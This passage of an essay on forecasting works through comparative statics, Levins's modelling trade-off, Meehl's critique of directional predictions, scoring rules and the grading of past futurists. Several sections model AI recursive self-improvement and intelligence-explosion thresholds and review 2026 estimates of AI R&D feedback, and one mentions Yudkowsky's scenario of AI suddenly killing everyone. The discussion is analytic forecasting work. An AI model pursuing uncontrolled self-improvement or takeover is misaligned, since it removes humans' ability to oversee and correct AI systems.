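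Exploratory engineering avoids Popper's objection because it uses only what people already know. It can still go wrong if they know less than the engineer thinks. In 2001 the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued that no machine could assemble things atom by atom because its fingers would be too fat and sticky. Drexler replied that his designs didn't use such fingers, and the two never agreed on what the chemistry allowed.

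### Signs without numbers

In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), the American economist Paul Samuelson asked what we can deduce from equations when we know only the signs of their terms. His method, comparative statics, compares a system in balance before and after an outside change.

Take the market for lithium, which goes into car batteries. Let D(p, a) be the amount that buyers want at price p, where a is the number of electric cars that people are ordering, and let S(p) be the amount that mines supply. The price settles where D(p, a) = S(p). If a rises by a small amount da, the price has to change by some dp that keeps the two sides equal:

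D_a da + D_p dp = S_p dp

Each subscript marks how much the function changes when that variable rises by one unit. Rearranging gives

dp/da = D_a / (S_p − D_p)

More cars mean more demand, so D_a is positive. At a higher price, mines supply more, so S_p is positive, and buyers want less, so D_p is negative. The fraction is therefore positive, and we know that the price rises without measuring any of these quantities. To know how much it rises, we need their values. Suppose that a one-dollar rise in price makes mines supply 2 tonnes more and buyers want 3 tonnes less. If new orders for cars add 100 tonnes to demand, the price goes up by 100/5, or $20. If mines and buyers both respond ten times as strongly, it goes up by only $2.

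The sign disappears if companies also open new mines. Let b be the number of mines, so that supply becomes S(p, b). Then

dp = (D_a da − S_b db) / (S_p − D_p)

The numerator is now one positive quantity minus another, so its sign depends on which is larger. If new mines add 150 tonnes to supply while new cars add 100 tonnes to demand, the price falls by $10. Something like this happened between late 2022 and 2024, when the price of lithium fell by more than 80% even though carmakers were buying more of it every year.

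However, the amount of lithium sold is still certain to rise, because more buyers and more mines both increase it. In the example, it rises by 130 tonnes. A forecaster who can't tell which way the price will go may still be able to say confidently that the world will use more lithium, so choosing which quantity to forecast is often the most useful thing a directional forecaster can do.

The simple supply-and-demand model assumes that producers will supply more only at a higher price. Over the long run, solar panel prices have fallen as production grew, because manufacturers learned from experience how to make panels more cheaply. A forecaster who applied the textbook model to panels would have expected growing demand to raise their price.

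Hands (2018), in *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science*, gives a similar warning about the textbook result that new firms entering a market lower the price. The result depends on many conditions, some of which nobody can check. For example, demand must not rise enough to offset the entry of new firms, the government must not control prices, and production must not become more expensive. Hands argues that such a model can explain a general pattern across many markets without explaining why a particular firm cut its price, and he reads Hayek's pattern prediction as a defence of models like this. A forecaster may likewise be right that entry tends to lower prices and still be wrong about next year's price in one industry.

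Definite predictions of direction also become rarer as a model grows. In a model of n linked markets, the formula for a price change contains sums of up to n! products, or 120 for five markets. The signs of the individual effects, without their sizes, determine the direction of the price change only when all the products in each sum have the same sign. A small model may give a definite direction mainly because it leaves out the forces that would make the direction doubtful.

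*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), for example, describes three effects of automation and new technology on jobs. Machines take over tasks that people did, which reduces the demand for labour. They also make goods cheaper, so people buy more and firms need more workers for the remaining tasks. New technology also creates tasks that didn't exist before. Because these effects work in opposite directions, theory can't determine in general whether automation raises or lowers the demand for labour.

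The conflict can be calculated for one industry. Suppose that labour is the only cost of making cloth, and that a machine halves the labour needed for each yard, which halves the price. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales are then multiplied by 2^ε, and because each yard needs half as much labour, employment is multiplied by 2^(ε−1). If ε is 0.5, about 29% of the jobs disappear. If ε is 1.5, the number of jobs rises by about 41%.

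The forecast "automation will destroy jobs in weaving" contains no number, but it is true only if the price elasticity of demand for cloth is below 1. This makes it a threshold claim, whose truth depends on whether some quantity exceeds a critical value. The economist James Bessen reports in *Learning by Doing* (2015) that machines took over 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, while the number of weavers in American factories grew. Jobs in the industry fell in the following century, when most people had as much cloth as they wanted. Someone who predicted in 1830 that there would be fewer weavers would have been wrong for several generations, even though machines did reduce the labour needed for each yard.

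Samuelson's method needs smooth curves and small changes. Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon removed both requirements in *Monotone Comparative Statics* (1994). Suppose electricity gets cheaper while a farmer is deciding how many pumps to install. If cheaper electricity never makes a worthwhile extra pump not worth buying, the farmer won't choose fewer pumps than before. The forecaster needs to know only how the farmer ranks his options, not how much money each one makes. When the farmer chooses several things at once, buying more of one must also not make it a mistake to buy more of another. If cheap electricity also leads him to install a system that recycles water, he may need fewer pumps. Milgrom and Shannon also proved that when these conditions fail, there is always some set of options from which the farmer would choose less.

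### Levins's trade-off

In 1966 the American ecologist Richard Levins defended models without numbers in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. He thought biologists wanted models that were general, realistic and precise, but could not have all three. A model of a single fishery can be realistic and give precise catches, but it applies to nothing else. A few simple equations for predators and prey are general and precise but leave out most of what animals do. Levins preferred to give up precision and use models that specified only whether one quantity rose or fell as another increased. He argued that a realistic model might have a hundred quantities, some of which would take a lifetime to measure, and that nobody would understand the answer.

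Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that no such trade-off has to exist. In the simplest population model, the population grows by a constant percentage forever. Adding a term for crowding makes the model more realistic, and also more general, because the old model is the special case in which crowding has no effect. The new model is also just as precise, since someone who has the numbers can calculate just as exactly. Levins replied that he had been writing about working scientists, who have limited time and money, not about the logic of equations.

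Orzack and Sober are probably right about the logic, but forecasters are in the position Levins described. Each term they add for realism requires them to measure another quantity, which is often impossible for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Levins also suggested a way to decide when to trust imprecise models. If several models simplify the world differently and still agree on a result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Orzack and Sober answered that if all the models are false, their agreement may only reflect an assumption they share. The same objection applies to the agreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky that growth would speed up, since both assumed that machines would eventually do the work of inventors.

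### "It will speed up" and "it will explode"

The difference between a direction and a threshold matters most for research that improves the researchers. In 1995 the American economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research produces technology. Let A be the level of technology and S the amount of research. The rate of progress, meaning the percentage by which A grows each year, is

g = δ × S^λ × A^(φ−1)

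The constant δ only sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate or wait for each other's work. The exponent φ measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last, because people found the easy ideas first.

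More research immediately raises g whenever λ is positive, whatever the other parameters are. This claim gives the direction of the change but not its size, as does the claim that progress will speed up because researchers think faster. But the speed-up may not last. If S jumps to a higher level and stays there, and φ is below 1, progress slows down again as A rises, though technology stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

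Suppose instead that S grows in proportion to A. This is roughly what would happen if AI did all the research and every improvement in software let the same computers do proportionally more of it. The rate of progress is then proportional to A^(λ+φ−1), so it keeps rising only if λ + φ is greater than 1. With λ at 0.5, progress accelerates if φ is 0.6 and slows down if φ is 0.4. The table shows the level of technology in both cases, and in the borderline case where φ is 0.5, if the level starts at 1 and is initially on course to double in a year.

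| Years | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 20 | 32 | 70 |
| 10 | 194 | 1,024 | 135,000 |
| 14.4 | about 1,000 | about 22,000 | infinite |

Progress would reach some physical limit before it became infinite, but "it will explode" is still a claim that λ + φ is above a threshold. After one year the two outer columns differ by about 5%, which would be very hard to measure, even though one leads to an explosion and the other to a slow decline in the rate of progress.

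Crossing the threshold doesn't determine how fast progress becomes either. In the accelerating case, progress takes 13 years to reach ten times its initial speed. The speed matters because people define an explosion differently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mean an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Progress that accelerates gradually might be an explosion by the first definition for many years before it is one by the second.

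In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion might not follow if ideas become harder to find or part of the process becomes a bottleneck.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even when each improvement needs more work than the last. This happens if the work that people or machines can do grows faster than the work required, for example because more of them work in parallel and share their results. The paper defines recursive self-improvement as a gain that continues along a sequence of systems, each of which helps to make the next, so a single system that helps to build a better one doesn't qualify.

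Yudkowsky recognised in 2013 that the question was about a quantity. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A burst of neutrons dies away if k is below 1 and grows without further help if k is above 1. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. When the team pulled out the last control rod, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was slow enough to control because 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

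Fermi could predict almost exactly how large his atomic pile had to be to sustain a chain reaction because he understood uranium atoms. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to make such a precise prediction about AI. He hoped that a formal model would give "mostly qualitative yes-or-no answers" to a handful of questions, and he thought that an AI could improve itself explosively. One of his reasons was that human intelligence had not needed exponentially more time to evolve at each stage. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it. He also listed evidence that seems to point the other way. Scientists publish exponentially more papers, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He thought that returns differed between fields and followed no single law.

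The answer to a threshold question can be reliable without precise measurement, but only if the quantity is far from the threshold. A nuclear bomb has a k of perhaps 2.3, so an engineer could be quite wrong about k and still correctly predict that the bomb would explode. With the Chicago pile, an error of a tenth of a percent could have given him the wrong answer.

Yudkowsky's simplest argument puts AI research far above the threshold. If computers double in speed every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then run on those computers, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and speeds become infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe the 36 months, but he took the argument as an important hint that progress would be much faster. In Jones's terms, it assumes that λ and φ are both 1, so their sum is 2. The assumed φ is too high. *Are Ideas Getting Harder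 to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, those figures imply a φ of about 0.8. The sum is still well above 1, which supports the direction Yudkowsky predicted, but data on chips are weak evidence about AI software, where ideas may run out faster.

### Estimates of the feedback in AI research

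The requirement that λ + φ exceed 1 applies when AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, a 1% rise in A raises the effective amount of research by only some smaller percentage, θ. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if

r × θ > 1, where r = λ / (1 − φ)

The quantity r is the return to research. If research effort grows by 1% a year for a long time, A eventually grows by r% a year, so past growth rates give an estimate of r. In the two outer columns of the table, r is 0.83 and 1.25.

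In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined past progress in software and AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the two found that φ by itself was below 1, so past discoveries alone don't make later ones come ever faster. Any lasting acceleration would need AI to add to the research effort. Eth and Davidson thought such acceleration was plausible once AI did all the work of AI research.

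The September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues is the most explicit attempt to find out whether it is already happening. In their estimate, A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability falls. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. For θ to reach 1, research effort must also grow by a factor of 2.7 over those 6.5 points, or about 15% per point.

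Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much each point has raised programmers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of about 9% a point, which makes θ a little under 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have required the same 16 points to make the engineers roughly ten times as productive. They conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

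The conclusion is sensitive to nearly every number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they cite another survey in which technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. If productivity only doubled, θ would fall to about 0.3. But 9% is an average, and recent models have probably helped much more than early ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold.

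The estimates of r vary just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list studies in which algorithmic efficiency grows between 2.5-fold a year, for the largest models, and 10-fold a year. If research effort triples every year, r is between 0.8 and 2.1. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With θ at 0.56, the value implied by a 9% gain, the product of r and θ is 0.7 if r is 1.2 and 1.07 if r is 1.9. The September 2026 measurements are therefore consistent with feedback on either side of the threshold, depending on which published estimate of r is used.

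Full automation would raise θ to about 1, and the outcome would then depend only on r. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They consider the evidence preliminary. It also isn't independent of the earlier work, because Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper and Whitfill also co-wrote the one by Cunningham and colleagues.

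Several things could prevent or delay an explosion. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and Chan and colleagues report that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Nobody has the data to tell whether they do. Training a large model can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argued in a July 2026 report for the research institute Epoch AI that limits on working in parallel could delay an explosion even after AI does all the research. In Jones's model this corresponds to a low λ. Revenue could have the opposite effect, because better AI brings in money that pays for more computers.

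The number can also change once progress starts to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If each accounts for half the cost of training, perfecting the one AI can improve will at most halve the total. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until somebody improved the other. They call this a growth spurt, and think AI research will probably have some, because AI can more easily improve things it can check quickly. During a spurt, a forecaster could correctly measure that progress was sustaining its own acceleration and still be wrong to extrapolate to an explosion.

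## How much a claim without numbers says, and how to test it

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that when a quantity rises as a forecaster predicted, the theory behind the forecast deserves hardly any credit. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, was criticising how his fellow psychologists tested their theories. They usually predicted only that one group of people would score higher than another. If it did, by more than chance would easily explain, they counted this as support for the theory.

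Meehl pointed out that any two groups differ at least slightly on almost anything a psychologist can measure. He and David Lykken analysed 45 variables, including birth order, religion and an interest in woodworking, for more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota. In 91% of the pairs of variables, they found a relationship too strong to attribute to chance. Meehl said he would confidently predict that, given enough people and good enough measurements, people who had just eaten would name colours at a different speed from people who had fasted for ten hours, although no interesting theory connects hunger with colours.

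If a difference almost always exists, a psychologist who predicts one is only predicting its direction. Meehl imagined drawing theories at random from one urn and experiments from another, then pairing them regardless of subject. With enough data, half of the experiments would still come out in the predicted direction, so a worthless theory has about an even chance of passing. Meehl compared passing such a test to a meteorologist's correctly predicting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

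Better data make a wrong theory more likely to pass a test if it predicts only a direction. Larger samples let psychologists detect smaller differences, and about half of those will go in the predicted direction whatever the theory. In physics, where theories predict a number, more accurate instruments leave less room for a measurement to agree with a wrong theory. *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) admits that its author had overlooked this point, even though Meehl put it in italics in his first paragraph.

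The objection applies to technology too. Almost every price, speed and number of users changes over thirty years, so someone who guesses "up" or "down" will often be right.

### How surprising the outcome was

Meehl's objection is easier to assess if surprise is measured in bits, as Hanson did for his growth modes. If people who don't know the theory would give an outcome probability p, a correct forecast of it carries −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and 4.3 bits if p is 0.05. If the theory made the outcome certain, the correct forecast also multiplies the odds on the theory by 1/p, which is 2 if p is 0.5 and 20 if p is 0.05.

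In a 1978 paper, Meehl imagined a series of increasingly exact forecasts from his own theory of the weather. The table gives the number of bits for each forecast, assuming that every April day has an independent 7 in 30 chance of rain and that May is just as wet.

| Forecast | Chance without the theory | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rain sometime in April | 99.97% | almost 0 |
| More rain in April than in May | about 50% | 1 |
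| Rain on exactly 7 days in April | 17% | 2.6 |
| Rain on 7 named days and no others | 1 in 12 million | 23.5 |

Meehl thought people would pay a little attention to the "exactly 7 days" forecast but still suspect luck, and would become seriously interested only when he named the days.

But a forecast can be informative without numbers. A forecast that the sun will rise at 6:42 tomorrow is exact to the minute, but it tells anyone with an almanac nothing new. A forecast in 1900 that people would one day walk on the Moon gave no size or date. If well-informed people would have given it a 1% chance, it carried 6.6 bits, far more than a forecast of the exact number of rainy days. Meehl's figure of one half applies to forecasts that a quantity will go up or down, whereas a forecast that something will happen at all can start from a much lower probability.

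The number of bits in a forecast also depends on what its audience already expects. A forecast of warming from coal was worth several bits in 1900, when most of the scientists who cared agreed with Ångström, and it is worth almost nothing now. This is a problem for the weak inside view, which Yudkowsky recommended only where the support is lopsided, because if everyone can see that it is lopsided, everyone would make the same forecast. Nearly everybody expects much faster engineers to speed up progress, so a speed-up would barely help us choose between Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence and anyone else's. The forecast may still be true and worth acting on, but its success would lend little support to bolder claims by the same person.

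Failures are more informative than successes. Suppose a theory predicts a rise, and a rise has a 95% chance if the theory is true and a 50% chance if it is false. A rise then multiplies the odds on the theory by 1.9, while a fall divides them by 10. Meehl complained that reviewers in psychology weighted successes and failures equally and considered a theory well supported if it had somewhat more successes.

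Ten correct predictions about unrelated quantities, each with an even chance of being right, carry 10 bits of information in total, and someone guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Meehl's objection is therefore very strong against a single success but much weaker against a long record, as long as each prediction was about as hard to get right as a coin toss.

### Correcting a hit rate for chance

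Many predictions of direction are easy to get right. If 80% of the indicators in a field rise over any decade, someone who always predicts "up" will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the field.

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, devised a test that corrects for this. It compares the forecaster's hit rate with the rate to expect if the forecasts had nothing to do with the outcomes. In the notation of statsmodels, a statistics library for programmers, the expected rate is

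p* = p_y p_z + (1 − p_y)(1 − p_z)

where p_y is the share of quantities that rose and p_z is the share of forecasts that were "up". For the person who always says "up", p* is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 80%, the same as the hit rate.

Another forecaster might make 100 calls in the same field, 70 "up" and 30 "down", and be right on 65 of the "up" calls and 15 of the "down" calls. Her hit rate is also 80%, but p* is only 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. The test divides the 18-point difference by its standard error, here 3.7 points, to get 4.9. A forecaster with no skill would score above 1.64 only about one time in twenty. For the person who always says "up", both the difference and the standard error are zero, so the test gives no result. Without any "down" calls, nobody can tell whether he would know when to make one.

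The result depends on the number of independent cases. With 20 calls in the same proportions, the forecaster would score only 2.2. Long-range technology forecasts tend to come true or fail together, since faster chips, cheaper phones and more internet users are largely one trend. A list of 100 such forecasts may therefore contain only a handful of independent tests.

Cook (2014), a teaching guide by the economist Steve Cook, shows that forecasts can be accurate about direction but very inaccurate about size. He made up a series of 100 values and two sets of forecasts, then applied a test of skill at predicting direction. The first set had an average squared error of 11 and scored 0.75, which is no evidence of skill. The second had an average squared error of about 44,600 but scored 10, which is strong evidence. Someone deciding whether to buy or sell would want the second set. Cook cites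 a 1991 study by Gordon Leitch and Ernest Tanner, who found that the profits from economic forecasts depended more on getting the direction right than on keeping the errors small.

Cook also gives a simpler example in which a quantity rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster predicts a fall of 0.5 each time, and another predicts a rise of 100.5. Cook reasonably prefers the second for market decisions, but that forecaster may have no skill either, because anyone who always says "up" is right every time in a series that always rises.

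### The cost of false precision

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake of giving figures more exact than his evidence justifies. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability he gave to what actually happened, measures how much this worsens his forecasts. He gets the best average score by stating exactly what he believes.

Suppose that one forecaster expects some technology in 2035, with a standard deviation of 3 years. Another expects it in 2045, with a standard deviation of 15. If both use bell curves, each one's score, apart from a constant, is

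−log₂ σ − 1.44 × (t − m)² / 2σ²

where t is the year the technology arrives, m is the centre of the forecast and σ is its standard deviation. A wide forecast loses points through log₂ σ, and a narrow one loses them through the squared error, which counts for more when σ is small.

If the technology arrives in 2035, the forecaster who named that year scores 2.6 bits more than his rival, because he gave that year about six times the probability his rival did. If it arrives in 2045, he scores 5.7 bits less, and if it arrives in 2055, 29 bits less. He scores higher for any arrival between 2029 and 2040. If 2035 and 2045 were the only possible years, he would need to be right more than two times in three for his narrower forecast to score better on average.

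People who listen to forecasts often reward precision even when the forecast is wrong. In one question from Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), participants learned that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987, and then chose between the estimates "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". About 90% preferred "140 to 150", although only the wider range contained the right answer. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people trade accuracy against informativeness. In their model, people dislike an estimate more the wider it is, and the larger its error is compared with its width.

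The logarithmic score has the same two parts, so we can use it to check whether the 90% chose well, though the answer depends on what they took the ranges to mean. "140 to 150" scores about 17 bits worse if each range was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the truth, but about 2 bits better if each was supposed to have a 50% chance.

Experiments on people who produce estimates suggest that the second reading is closer to what they mean. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answers to 42 general knowledge questions. The ranges contained the answer 43% of the time. The typical participant would have had to make them 17 times as wide to reach 95%. The ranges were not significantly wider than those of people who gave a best guess and a likely error. But the widths were still informative,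 because each person usually made larger errors on the questions where they gave wider ranges.

Psychologists usually call such narrow ranges overconfident. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author think this judgement is hasty, because a good guess has to be narrow enough to be informative. Someone who names one candidate as the winner of a nomination is more informative than someone who names two, but is also more likely to be wrong. This is a fair defence of guesses in conversation, but it doesn't help someone who takes a stated 95% literally and plans a power station around it.

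Yaniv and Foster add that listeners can reward an informative estimate as soon as they hear it, but can reward accuracy only when the answer is known. That delay is a few seconds for a general knowledge question and most of a career for a forecast about 2045. The forecaster therefore has a strong incentive to name a year and little reason to fear being wrong about it.

### Forecasts that can't turn out wrong

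All these scores need a forecast that could turn out wrong. If someone predicts that machines will one day do all factory work and gives no date, the prediction is consistent with any number of years in which people still work in factories, so events can confirm it but never refute it. Someone might still refute it with a theory showing that such machines are impossible, as physicists did with perpetual motion.

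Undated forecasts can make a poor record look perfect. Suppose a forecaster makes 30 of them, and 12 come true within twenty years. He can claim 12 successes and no failures because the other 18 are still open, though they may all be false.

Even a loose view about timing would help test a claim that an event will happen. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that it will, and thinks that if it does, it is equally likely to come in any of the next hundred years. After 50 years without the event, he should be 82% sure that it will still happen, and after 90 years, 47%. If he has no view about timing at all, he never has a reason to lower his confidence.

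A forecaster can also protect a claim by blaming something else when it fails. Meehl noted that nobody can derive a prediction from a theory alone. A psychologist who tests whether social anxiety affects eyesight has to assume that her questionnaire picks out anxious people and that her experiment makes them anxious. If she finds no effect, the theory may be wrong, or one of those assumptions may be. Technology forecasters make similar assumptions about funding, regulation and what customers want, often without stating them, and can blame them after a forecast fails.

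A vaguely worded forecast can seem correct after very different outcomes. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that advanced AI would transform the economy gradually, and that AI would be merely very powerful before it became incredibly powerful. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in a written chat, where Yudkowsky objected that statements like this are often "true, but not the way the person visualized them." Fermi's nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it went critical. The Wright brothers had prototypes before their first successful plane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Yudkowsky wrote that however suddenly AI arrived, people could look back and find earlier systems that seemed to foreshadow it.

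In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Someone who grades a vague forecast after the event is open to the same bias, and different graders have scored Kurzweil's forecasts very differently. The forecaster should write down what would count as a success before the outcome is known, and someone else should do the grading.

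### Four repairs to one forecast

The forecast "AI will make the world economy grow faster" gives only a direction. It doesn't specify faster than what, for how long or by when, so almost any future could seem to confirm it.

The simplest way to improve such a claim is to attach a probability. Suppose the forecaster says 90% and a sceptic says 50%. On the logarithmic score, the forecaster beats the sceptic by 0.85 bits if growth speeds up and loses by 2.3 bits if it doesn't. If he had said 99%, he would have won by 0.99 bits or lost by 5.6, risking far more for very little extra gain. Stating a probability thus allows overconfidence to be penalized and, across many forecasts, lets others check his calibration. But it doesn't clarify the wording or set a deadline, so on its own it can't settle whether this forecast came true.

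Another way to make a forecast testable without giving a date is to make it conditional on an event. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did this in *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020). The question's 174 forecasters together gave a 58% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. They don't have to say when human-level AI will arrive, because the 15 years start only when it does. World output normally grows by about 3% a year, so a year of 30% growth would be hard to dispute.

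If human-level AI never arrives, though, nobody is right or wrong. People may also disagree about whether it has arrived, so the condition can be vague even when the outcome is precise. The 58% alone doesn't show that the forecasters expect AI to cause the growth. To show that, we would also need their probability of 30% growth without human-level AI, which is presumably close to zero.

Christiano predicted the order of two events, saying that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If growth speeds up gradually, the slower doubling should come first. If AI becomes powerful very suddenly, output may double within a year without first doubling over four.

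Yudkowsky was willing to argue the opposite, if an AI that consumed the solar system within days counted as doubling world output. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. The two men had found a claim on which they clearly disagreed without either having to give a date, although nobody would be alive to record the result if Yudkowsky were right.

An ordering claim can also have a base rate. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. It found only two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. There was probably another case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Estimates of output that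 far back are very rough. The record favours Christiano's ordering, but the exceptions came when people were changing how they produced nearly everything, and AI might bring about another such change.

In a simple model of world output, Christiano's ordering holds only if AI output multiplies by less than about 3.2 each year. The model, from a comment evidently by Christiano under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, adds the output of humans to the output of AI. Suppose human output grows by 3% a year and AI output starts very small. If AI output triples every year, world output grows 2.2-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so Christiano is right. If AI output quadruples every year, world output grows only 1.7-fold in those four years, and he is wrong. If AI output grows tenfold every year, world output rises by only about 26% in that time.

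According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano put the chance that his ordering would fail at about one in three. The commenter raised this from 30% to 40–50%, but mostly expected the ordering to fail narrowly. He also thought the result could depend on how economists valued research done by AI, so even a carefully worded ordering claim can end in a dispute about measurement.

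Forecasters on Metaculus were also divided. In April 2025, 221 people gave Christiano's claim a 57% chance in Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020) adds a deadline of 2050, and 92 people gave that 43%. Christiano's claim requires a four-year doubling, so if the 43% is right, 57% is too high for the period before 2050. Either the larger group expected doublings after 2050, or the two groups disagreed.

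The remaining way to make the forecast testable is to tie it to a set of dated indicators. In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner proposed splitting a large question into small ones that events will soon answer. A forecast that Korea is heading for war is hard to score, but people can score forecasts of whether North Korea will test a rocket or a nuclear device this year. The answers gradually make one view of the large question more likely than another.

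The commenter suggested a good indicator for Christiano's claim, the revenue AI brings in before it transforms the economy. He thought that if revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars, the four-year doubling will very probably come first. Suppose a forecaster gives Christiano's ordering a 60% chance. She thinks AI revenue has a 50% chance of passing $1 trillion a year by 2030 if the ordering is right, and 20% if it is wrong. If revenue passes $1 trillion by then, she should raise her 60% to 79%. If it doesn't, she should lower it to 48%. Her figures also imply a 38% chance that revenue will pass $1 trillion, which anyone can score in 2030.

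She has to write down the 50% and the 20% in advance, or she could decide later that she had expected either result. Ten indicators that all depend on the price of computing power would also be little better than one.

Choosing indicators is difficult, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has developed a method for it called conditional trees. For a 2024 report, its researchers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, which events in the coming years would most change their minds about the risk from AI. The researchers turned the responses into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each question would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. By their estimates, the questions due to be settled by 2030 were on average about nine times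 as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, but only the outcomes can show whether these were the right events to watch.

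## How past futurists did on what would happen and when

Many forecasts from the last century have passed their dates, so people can now grade them. The published scores of well-known futurists range from 3% to 86%, and much of the difference comes from what the grader counts as right. Most graders give a forecast such as "By 2000, most homes will have a videophone" a single mark for both the event and its date. A forecaster who predicted every invention correctly but always twenty years too early would therefore score about as badly as one who got all the inventions wrong.

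### Opposite verdicts on famous futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research group Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He wanted to answer a common objection to forecasts about advanced AI, that earlier thinkers were hopeless at predicting the distant future. He chose these three because they were famous for their stories rather than for successful forecasts. Arb ignored the fiction and searched about a third of their non-fiction.

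Spicer writes in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that the project took about eight person-weeks. A prediction scored two points if it was unambiguously right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was unambiguously wrong. Arb also rated how hard each prediction was, from things everyone already knew to things no trend pointed to.

Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky thought this record was fine overall. Asimov impressed him most, because many of his correct predictions were far from obvious when he made them. Some of Heinlein's successes were predictions that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. Heinlein also predicted in one place that people would conquer the common cold and in another that they would still be looking for a cure, so one of the two was almost certain to be right.

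The programmer Dan Luu reached the opposite verdict in the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Patrick Dixon, a British writer on business trends, scored 10%, and Ray Kurzweil scored 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on his 1997 book, of which Luu read about half. Luu found only a few gradable predictions by Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill, and all of them were wrong.

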